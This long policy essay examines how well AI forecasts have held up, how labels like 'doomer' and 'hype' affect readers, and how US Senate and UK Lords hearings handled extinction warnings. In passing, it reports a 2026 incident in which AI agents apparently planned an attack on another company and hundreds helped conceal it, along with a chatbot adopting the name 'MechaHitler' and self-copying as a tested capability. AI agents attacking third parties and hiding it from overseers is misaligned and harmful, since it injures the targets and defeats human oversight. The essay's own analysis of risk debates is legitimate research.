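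Whether von der Leyen was right depends on what "approach" means. Her prediction came true in 2026, most obviously in mathematics, if it means that AI can do some kinds of difficult reasoning as well as experts, but not if it means that AI can reason as well as people across nearly all intellectual work. Under the expert panel's definition, human-level AI must beat most professionals in every desk job at a reasonable cost. In spring 2026, the experts' median date for that was still 2050, the year she had called outdated.

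The signatories were wrong to be so confident that the statement was inaccurate, because it was roughly correct on its weaker and more natural reading. They were right about her sources. A Commission president should not base a forecast on three men who sell AI or the chips it runs on when she could ask independent scientists. But asking them would probably have made the forecast worse, since most of the researchers surveyed expected much slower progress. The signatories' demand for formal proof was also misplaced, because nobody can formally prove a forecast of what engineers will or will not build next year.

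### Famous misses and vague wording

Critics can easily find failed forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. That was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023.

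Predictions usually become famous because they are extreme, so a list of famous predictions will contain a higher share of failures than a forecaster's complete record. The State of AI Report, an annual survey run by investors, has graded every prediction it made from 2018 to 2025.

| Record | Predictions | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, for 2022–2024 | 35 | 54% | 26% | 20% |
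| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | 69 | 48% | 19% | 33% |
| AI Forecast Ledger, settled predictions | 5 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The first two rows are similar, but they don't show that Kokotajlo is at least as good as the investors. His claims reached up to three years ahead and theirs only one, which counts in his favor, but some of his were easy, such as that hype would be building in 2022. No single judge has graded both sets for difficulty.

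Judges also disagree about what a prediction meant. Sam Altman forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the Ledger marks this as a failure. *AI 2027* predicted that AIs would function more like employees that year, and its authors graded this "fairly accurate". In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would build substantially bigger models in 2024. The outside grader listed that among his most impressive successes, while Collier counted it as a miss.

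Some statements can't be graded. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that humanity has "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. No observation would show that the time to decide had run out. The same collection includes a prediction by the journalist Kevin Roose that a company will claim to have built human-level AI, probably in 2026 or 2027. That can be graded, but it would come true even if the company's claim were false.

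Some forecasts give a date but no clear probability, which makes them hard to score. Anthropic has forecast extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* predicts that this will be clearly false by the middle of that year. But it is hard to tell how likely Anthropic thought its forecast was. If the forecast fails, its Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.36 at a probability of 60 percent and 0.04 at 20 percent.

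Labels make this worse because critics attach them to people. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a reason to doubt his judgment of how fast AI will spread through a profession, but a much weaker reason to doubt his estimate of the danger from machines smarter than people. Calling him a doomer would combine both forecasts into a single reputation.

### Speed and catastrophe

Someone who correctly forecast the speed of AI progress may still be wrong about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, participants with better short-term accuracy were about as worried about long-term risk as the rest (the correlation was close to zero). Neither side can yet claim to have the better forecasters. The result comes from only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, so there might be a real connection that was too weak to detect.

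People who agree about next year's test scores can also disagree about what will follow. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether high scores mean that AI can do real work. Predicting the scores correctly won't settle that, much less whether such AI would act against people.

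Predictions of lesser harms have a mixed record. Kokotajlo overestimated propaganda, and the survey's respondents underestimated AI's help with biological weapons. *AI 2027* was too optimistic at least once, when it predicted that by late 2025 chatbots in ordinary use would no longer behave as shockingly as some had in 2023 and 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that the "MechaHitler" episode, in which Musk's chatbot Grok adopted that name, may be a counterexample.

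Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about which forecasts are right. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, if taken as exactly 10 percent and spread evenly over the decade, is about 1 percent a year. Someone who initially thought that estimate and zero risk equally likely to be right would still give Hubinger's view a probability of 49.7 percent after one safe year and about 47 percent after ten.

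People could learn more from smaller events, if the two sides disagree about how often they will happen. Someone who expects AI agents to attack outside companies every few months and someone who thinks the Hugging Face attack was a freak event could each write down the probability of another such attack in 2027, and see within a year whose forecast scored better.

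## What experiments and surveys show about the effect on readers

No one seems to have published an experiment in which readers see the same AI forecast with or without the word "doomer", "alarmist" or "hype", or one in which the same forecast is randomly attributed to different forecasters. The evidence on how the labels affect readers is therefore indirect. Researchers have varied the kind of danger in a headline, the year in a forecast and the wording of articles about AI, and pollsters have asked people why they reject warnings of extinction.

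A label might lower a reader's belief in a forecast, trust in the forecaster or support for the forecaster's policies. It might lower only one of these, since people's beliefs about AI and their views on policy often change independently.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics such as Lennard, and an opinion piece in Scientific American, have complained that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

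The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Another saw five about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about benefits. The control group saw no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different subjects in a similar tone.

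Participants in Study 1 then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. The researchers came to suspect that people were mixing likelihood and impact in their answers, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. They used all three measures in Study 3.

Readers of the catastrophe headlines became more worried about catastrophe, rating AI's ability to cause one 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points higher in Study 3. If such headlines distracted people from present harms, as critics complain, these readers should also have become less worried about those harms.

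| Rating of present harms by readers of catastrophe headlines, compared with the control group | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are in the opposite direction from the one the complaint implies. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the likelihood that a few of so many tests would look significant by chance. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the one result that could support the complaint, just missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, and it did not recur in Study 3. A plain average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.15 points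 on a ten-point scale, which would be a very mild distraction even if it were real.

In every group, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Most of the public therefore agrees with critics who want more attention for bias and job losses, and warnings of catastrophe don't seem to reduce that support. Hoes concluded cautiously, in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" weaken alertness to present ones. She was not an obvious ally of the people giving the warnings, having announced the result in a post that called the threat "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objected to the phrase but pointed out that any bias of hers would have favored the opposite result.

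The experiments tested whether catastrophe headlines make individual readers care less about other harms, minutes after reading. They did not test whether an editor who runs a story about extinction drops one about biased software, or whether donors and officials have less time for problems like biased software. All three studies are compatible with the complaint that extinction coverage has those effects. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the subject of the headlines but not the speaker, and they attached no label to anyone. Their work shows that catastrophe headlines probably don't make readers care less about other harms, which is a common reason for disapproving of "doomer" coverage, but it doesn't show what effect the label has.

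### Whether the warnings persuade or mobilize people

In one experiment, warnings about AI changed readers' opinions, an effect that a label might undo. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The study measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. The answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not, and the answers about safety testing were 37 times more probable.

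The result on testing is less solid than it looks from the number, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. The question about society was the same both times. The evidence was inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, which is what the people called doomers mostly warn about.

These 97 readers were a side group in a larger experiment on wording. The other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI in one of two versions. One described the software in human terms, as something that thinks and makes decisions, while the other gave the same facts without such language. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. This is the closest thing to a test of loaded words with the content held fixed, and it suggests that a single word may affect readers less than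 either side supposes. The comparison is loose, though, because "doomer" conveys that someone has already judged the forecaster ridiculous.

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about forecasts of human-level AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. They varied the forecast arrival date from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses to happen or their support for retraining and a universal basic income. If moving a forecast by 34 years barely changes what readers expect, calling it hype probably can't change their expectations much either. The label could still damage the forecaster's reputation, which Menon and Zhang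 did not study.

A longer and more forceful warning had a larger effect on a friendlier audience. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

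The 89 survey respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, with 29 people raising their estimate, 6 lowering it and 54 leaving it unchanged. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

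These people had chosen to attend an evening talk on a book with that title, and they arrived with an average estimate about three times as high as the 16.2 percent average among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The survey had no control group, one of its two authors was the speaker, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard for an hour. The survey is fair evidence that a blunt warning doesn't repel everyone who hears it, but it provides very little evidence about how people react to the same argument in a headline with "doomer" in it.

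*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked about action rather than belief. It asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

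Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last among the six themes in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers work for organizations that campaign or advise on AI, and they describe themselves as people moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger. There is some reason to trust them because they reported that the argument that convinced them doesn't work on most other people.

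The researchers offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. The method also only compares messages with each other, so the one that ranks last may still persuade people who hear nothing else. The results are people's guesses about their own behavior, since no one actually signed a petition.

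The Harvard survey and the message test are compatible. An hour of argument can raise a person's estimate of the danger even if a single sentence about that danger is less effective than one about their child. The message test is a reason to be cautious about blaming the labels for the failure of extinction warnings to produce a mass movement by late 2025. The subject itself was hard to rally people around, and the labels may have had little to do with that failure.

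### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement

People who reject a warning might be repeating what critics say about the people who gave it. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, allows a rough check of this. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the one-sentence statement in May 2023. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the reasons given by the 31 percent who disagreed. One answer could fall under several headings.

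| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Most of these people disputed the danger or its importance. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and others named climate change as more urgent. One remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. The closest thing to a label was calling the danger science fiction, which only about ten people did, although a few others complained of "doom and gloom" or "catastrophic fairy tales".

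The reasons do not include the financial motives of the people who signed the statement. Ordinary skeptics' reasons in 2023 therefore fit the accuracy account better than the identity account. This is only weak evidence, since the survey asked about the statement itself and gave people no particular reason to mention who had signed it. The survey also predates most of the political attacks on Amodei and effective altruism.

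Several of the objections are weaker now. Someone who said in 2023 that AI merely rewrites information would have to argue differently after a summer in which AI agents planned an attack on another company. People who put other dangers first could still hold their view, because no AI result can settle which dangers should come first.

### What the speaker's name adds

The consulting firm Engagious came closest to varying the speaker. In July and August 2026 it played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions continuously with a dial. The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the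 three names with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of. This change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer saw the warning as fearmongering.

This is weak evidence that an event persuades people better than an executive's word, because Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random, published no scores, and changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, it added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have helped by itself. The test also compared famous names with a story, so it can't show how people would have responded to the same warning from a professor.

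Participants in the first round also supported all six safety measures in the script, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This result may matter more for policy. If it is generally true, a critic could convince the public that the forecasters are alarmists without reducing support for the policies the forecasters want.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an earlier test of written arguments, also found little deference to authority. The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising readers' estimates of the risk, which the write-up calls interesting because people constantly cite expert opinion in public. If readers don't defer to experts in the first place, a label has less trust to damage.

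People can believe a warning about AI without trusting the person who gives it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 American adults. One question quoted Musk's statement that AI is a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and asked whether they trusted him to manage it. Many agreed with the warning, but most did not trust him. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building the thing he warned about. This made them doubt him, though not necessarily the danger, and it is the same contradiction that Moreno and Sinofsky saw in Amodei.

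Michael Toscano and Lyman Stone of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, showed American voters quotations about AI without naming the speakers and reported the results in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Thirty-five percent agreed with David Sacks's call to cut red tape. The lowest share, 32 percent, agreed with a passage by the investor Marc Andreessen that described AI as a moral obligation and "far from a risk that we should fear".

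The experiment is incomplete because Toscano and Stone did not also show the same quotations with names to another random group. That comparison would have measured what each name adds. Without it, their figures show only that voters don't much like arguments against fearing AI when the speaker is unnamed. None of the quotations was a forecast of extinction.

Polls over time are even harder to interpret. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Trump's allies took up the word "doomer" during those years, so the label may have kept conservatives' concern from rising too. But it is just as possible that liberals became more worried because they distrust the technology executives around Trump. Conservatives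 did not become noticeably less worried, which is evidence against any strong claim that ridicule reduced their concern.

Concern about AI remains widespread despite the labels. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon resigned, 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In an October poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast. No poll can rule out that concern would have been even higher if nobody had ever used the word "doomer".

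### An experiment on the labels themselves

To measure a label's effect, researchers would show people the same forecast and vary the speaker and the label randomly and independently. The 2023 extinction statement is unusually convenient for this because Hinton, a retired professor, and Altman, a chief executive, both signed it, so researchers can truthfully attribute it to either man. Participants would read a short news item reporting that one of them had endorsed the statement. For each man, half of the items would add that critics call such people "doomers". A control group would read nothing, to show what people believe without the warning.

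Everyone would then estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, rate their trust in the speaker, and say whether they support particular policies, such as mandatory safety testing. Suppose people who read nothing give an average probability of 10 percent, and the rest answer as follows. The figures are invented.

| Speaker | No label | "Doomer" | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired professor | 20% | 18% | −2 points |
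| Chief executive | 16% | 10% | −6 points |

Here the label removes a fifth of the professor's influence and all of the executive's. Statisticians call the 4-point difference between the two effects an interaction, and it would show that a label does more damage to a speaker whom readers already have a reason to doubt. If the label lowered trust in both men but did not change the probabilities, it would insult them without much effect on their argument.

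Detecting an interaction, meaning a difference in the label's effect between the two speakers, requires a larger sample than detecting the label's average effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 780 people across the four groups. They need about 3,100 to detect an interaction of the same size and about 12,500 to detect one half as large, which is somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three studies together.

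A fuller version would also vary who applies the label. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) tested warning labels on false news stories. Every kind of warning reduced trust in the stories, but the effect of warnings from fact-checkers, the platform or other users depended on how much readers already trusted news organizations. "Doomer" may work similarly, persuading readers who like the critic and irritating those who don't. But a politician's label for a scientist is much vaguer than a fact-checker's verdict, so this result is only a reason to run the test. Another group should read a specific objection to the forecast instead of the label, since critics with a good argument would want to know whether the insult adds anything to it. Surveying all the participants again a month later would show whether any effects last.

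This experiment would measure how labels affect readers, but it wouldn't show why critics choose their targets. To study that, researchers could give journalists a forecast of human-level AI by 2030, vary both the forecaster's employer and the quality of the supporting evidence, and ask for a headline and first paragraph. Because the forecast would stay the same, the results could separate the accuracy account from the identity account even if nearly all the boldest forecasts in real coverage come from the same few organizations.

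## How the labels were used in hearings and by legislators

Hearing transcripts, written testimony and committee reports are better evidence about legislators than experiments on ordinary readers. Such experiments reveal little about people who can summon a forecaster, question them under oath and draft a law afterwards. The hearing records can show who was invited, what dates or probabilities the witnesses gave, whether anyone responded with "hype", "doomer", "alarmist" or a similar label, and what the members asked about next.

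### The Senate hearings of May and July 2023

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened by playing a software-generated imitation of his voice reading a script written by ChatGPT. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out to be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

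Blumenthal then read Altman a sentence from his earlier writing, in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal immediately suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman didn't correct him, but talked about employment and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

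Marcus also addressed jobs, saying that human-level AI was not that close "despite all of the media hype" and guessing that it might take 50 years. But he told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not yet said what was. When Blumenthal pressed him, Altman answered that the industry could cause significant harm to the world and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He still did not mention extinction, though two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement that did.

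Marcus used "hype" to dispute a timeline, but he did not oppose regulation. He wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before release, much as doctors test a drug, and perhaps an international research body like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Nor did his use of "hype" make him an opponent of AI warnings, since he tried harder than anyone else in the room to get the gravest warning on the record.

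Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, raised the most lurid scenario of the day. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name the reforms they would make. Marcus and Altman answered this apocalyptic premise with fairly ordinary regulatory ideas. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, a monitoring agency able to recall products, and money for safety research. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, tests of dangerous abilities such as whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, and independent audits.

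On July 25 the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Amodei said there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply all the missing knowledge for a large biological attack. Bengio said that he and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now thought it could come "within a few years or decades". Russell gave no date, but said many researchers now saw human-level AI on the horizon. He compared humanity's neglect of Alan Turing's 1951 warning about machines taking control to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens.

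According to Hendrix's July *Transcript* (2023), Blumenthal praised the witnesses for "objective fact-based views" and said the future was "not science fiction or fantasy". He then asked about the 2024 election. Hawley asked Amodei how much of Anthropic belonged to Google, and whether Google might build Anthropic's AI into its search engine to hold people's attention. Amodei agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 percent sounded broadly correct.

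Hawley asked about the forecaster's identity but did not use the answers to dispute the forecast. He was worried about a few companies controlling the technology, a concern compatible with any view about biological weapons. His questions drew out something close to the disclosure that Weiss-Blatt wants from journalists, and he did not label anyone.

*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes later exchanges that returned to loss of control. Blumenthal told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", which was a bolder claim than any they had made. Amodei replied that truly autonomous AI would take longer than the two to three years he had given for biological risks, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio repeated that it could be a few years or a couple of decades, and added that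 good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely. The subcommittee also discussed how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips. Blumenthal predicted that AI development would not pause, because the industry was in a gold rush.

A forecaster can get a reputation for exaggeration or mildness partly from other people's summaries. In May, a senator turned a claim about extinction into one about jobs, and in July the same senator shortened the witnesses' timelines. Bengio quoted Altman as saying that things could go "terribly wrong", which was stronger than Altman's actual words, "quite wrong".

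### The closed forum on "doomsday scenarios"

Later in 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, replaced some of the usual hearings with a series of private meetings between senators and outside experts. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* lists "guarding against doomsday scenarios" among his planned topics, along with copyright, privacy and the workforce. After the first forum, in September, Schumer named doomsday scenarios among the negatives that government guardrails should minimize, according to Senate Democrats' *Transcript*. He used "doomsday" to name a legitimate subject for discussion.

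The eighth forum, on December 6, dealt with that item. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists 15 guests. Bengio and Russell returned, and Anthropic and OpenAI each sent someone. Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, represented the most pessimistic group in the field. The skeptics included Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs an investment fund, and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. There is no public transcript, but the guests' written statements are available.

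In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer asked for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and said the aim was not to cause panic. He also asked everyone to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons, because he found the comparisons clumsy. In their own statements, Ng compared AI to electricity and electric motors, and Bengio argued that governments should know where the most advanced models are, as they know where uranium is.

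In a written statement to the AI Insight Forum, MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon (2023) reported that a growing number of researchers expected human-level AI within a decade, and potentially within a few years. He wrote that extinction was the most likely outcome if anyone built AI smarter than people before learning how to control it, though he did not think the AI of 2023 posed an existential threat. He wanted an office with power to license advanced AI, a registry of the chips used to train it, and an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe.

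In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio estimated that human-level AI was a few years to a few decades away, and attributed the same estimate to Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. LeCun is one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings, so if Bengio described his view correctly, the three men disagreed about the risk and hardly at all about the timeline. Bengio mainly proposed requiring developers of potentially catastrophic AI to demonstrate its safety before they finish training it, as drug companies must before selling a drug.

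The first heading of Andrew Ng's *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) refers to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Ng acknowledged that some people were sincere, then listed the rewards for creating hype about danger. In his account, large companies could get burdensome rules that would keep out new competitors, nonprofits could raise money to fight imaginary dangers, and individuals could earn speaking fees. As an AI investor, Ng had interests too, since rules that raised the cost of developing AI could hurt the companies he backed.

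Ng's remarks about motives fit the identity account, but he also gave numbers, which critics of these warnings seldom do. He divided one route to extinction within a hundred years into three steps: a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and the leading system acquires the means, such as access to nuclear weapons. He put the chances of these steps at less than 0.1 percent, 1 percent and 1 percent, respectively.

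P(extinction by this route) = 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000,000

At that rate AI would wipe out humanity in this way about once in a billion years. Ng described the calculation as hypothetical and his assumptions as debatable, and both cautions are needed. Multiplying the three figures is correct only if each is the chance of its step given that the earlier steps have happened. An AI that had decided to kill everyone would presumably work hard at hiding and at getting weapons, so the second and third chances could be much higher than they seem when considered separately. With invented figures of 10, 50 and 10 percent, the same calculation gives 0.5 percent, which is 50,000 times Ng's result. The calculation also leaves out every other way AI could wipe out humanity.

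Still, Ng's method is more useful than his label, because someone who disagrees can say which step is wrong. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is a reason to raise the second figure, because hundreds of agents took part or helped conceal it, although they all came from one company.

In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Omaar warned policymakers about "grandiose, uncertain claims" and "apocalyptic religious language". Her main example was the investor Ian Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI". She compared such claims to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm, and nobody had an equally good reason to think superintelligence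 would be safe.

Omaar still thought senators should pay attention to the subject, because experts disagreed and policymakers could not tell which of them were right. She proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define human-level AI, develop tests for it, and plan what to do if someone built it.

The two sides do not seem to have persuaded each other. Attendees described a clear divide, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, although Schumer told reporters that the panelists had been calmer than many public warnings. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped organize the forum, said it would be easy to sort every risk as doomsday or not, but that there were "many gradations in between". He wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring those gradations, which single labels like "doomer" and "hype" do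 not provide.

*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) lists four points on which Schumer thought everybody could agree. One is that research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is key to reducing existential risk, and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. Ng had called the topic "overhyped", but this evidently did not persuade Schumer, the host, to drop it.

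Ng also feared that sensational warnings would use up the limited time that Congress and the White House have for AI, a claim that hearing records can partly test. The 2023 hearings don't fit it very well. After witnesses talked about loss of control, senators asked about elections, Google, jobs and Taiwan. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office on the May session, has election integrity and company liability in its headline. The warnings may still have taken up time elsewhere, but in these two hearings senators, if anything, moved past them quickly.

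### The House of Lords and the race with China

A committee of the British Parliament soon sided with the skeptics. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) drew on evidence from Google DeepMind, the German AI company Aleph Alpha, academics and government offices, and covered the next three years. Its introduction, as reproduced by Lancaster University, describes two camps: "Some believe the developments are over-hyped", while others worry about machines that escape human understanding and control. "Hype" here refers to exaggerated progress, whereas Ng's statement, written two months earlier, used it for the fear of AI.

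The committee concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It wanted more attention to opportunities and near-term risks, and warned that Britain could otherwise "miss out on the AI goldrush", as quoted in LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI* (2024). It also saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture. The committee forecast that an existential catastrophe would almost certainly not happen within three years and very probably not within ten.

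This forecast is better than a label because it gives a date and a rough probability. The three years end in early 2027, and the first half of the forecast will presumably turn out to be right. That won't prove the worried witnesses wrong, since Bengio's range extended to a few decades.

In September 2024, two years before Jacob Coxon resigned, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee asked people who had left AI companies what they had seen. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI; Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google; Helen Toner, a researcher and former member of OpenAI's board; and David Evan Harris, a policy adviser.

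On May 8, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The witnesses were OpenAI's Sam Altman, the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the data center company CoreWeave, and the president of Microsoft. Much of the discussion was about staying ahead of China, and about the chips and electricity this would take. Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency in 2023, now said that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be disastrous for America's lead.

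None of the four witnesses had come to warn about extinction. A chair who selects only executives and asks them how to win doesn't need to dismiss forecasts of catastrophe as hype, because they may never come up. The emphasis on China also supports moving quickly whether or not the forecasters are right about timing. If superintelligence is a few years away, someone who fears China getting it first has more reason to hurry.

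### Congress after Coxon's resignation

Coxon's warning of September 8, 2026, made extinction a central topic in Congress again. He had spent only four months at Anthropic, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Current employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and Samuel Marks wrote that this could happen in the next few years.

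Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but a handful of Republicans joined them:

- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.
- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, which he had introduced with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. Moran also wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence.
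- Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI drawn from both parties.

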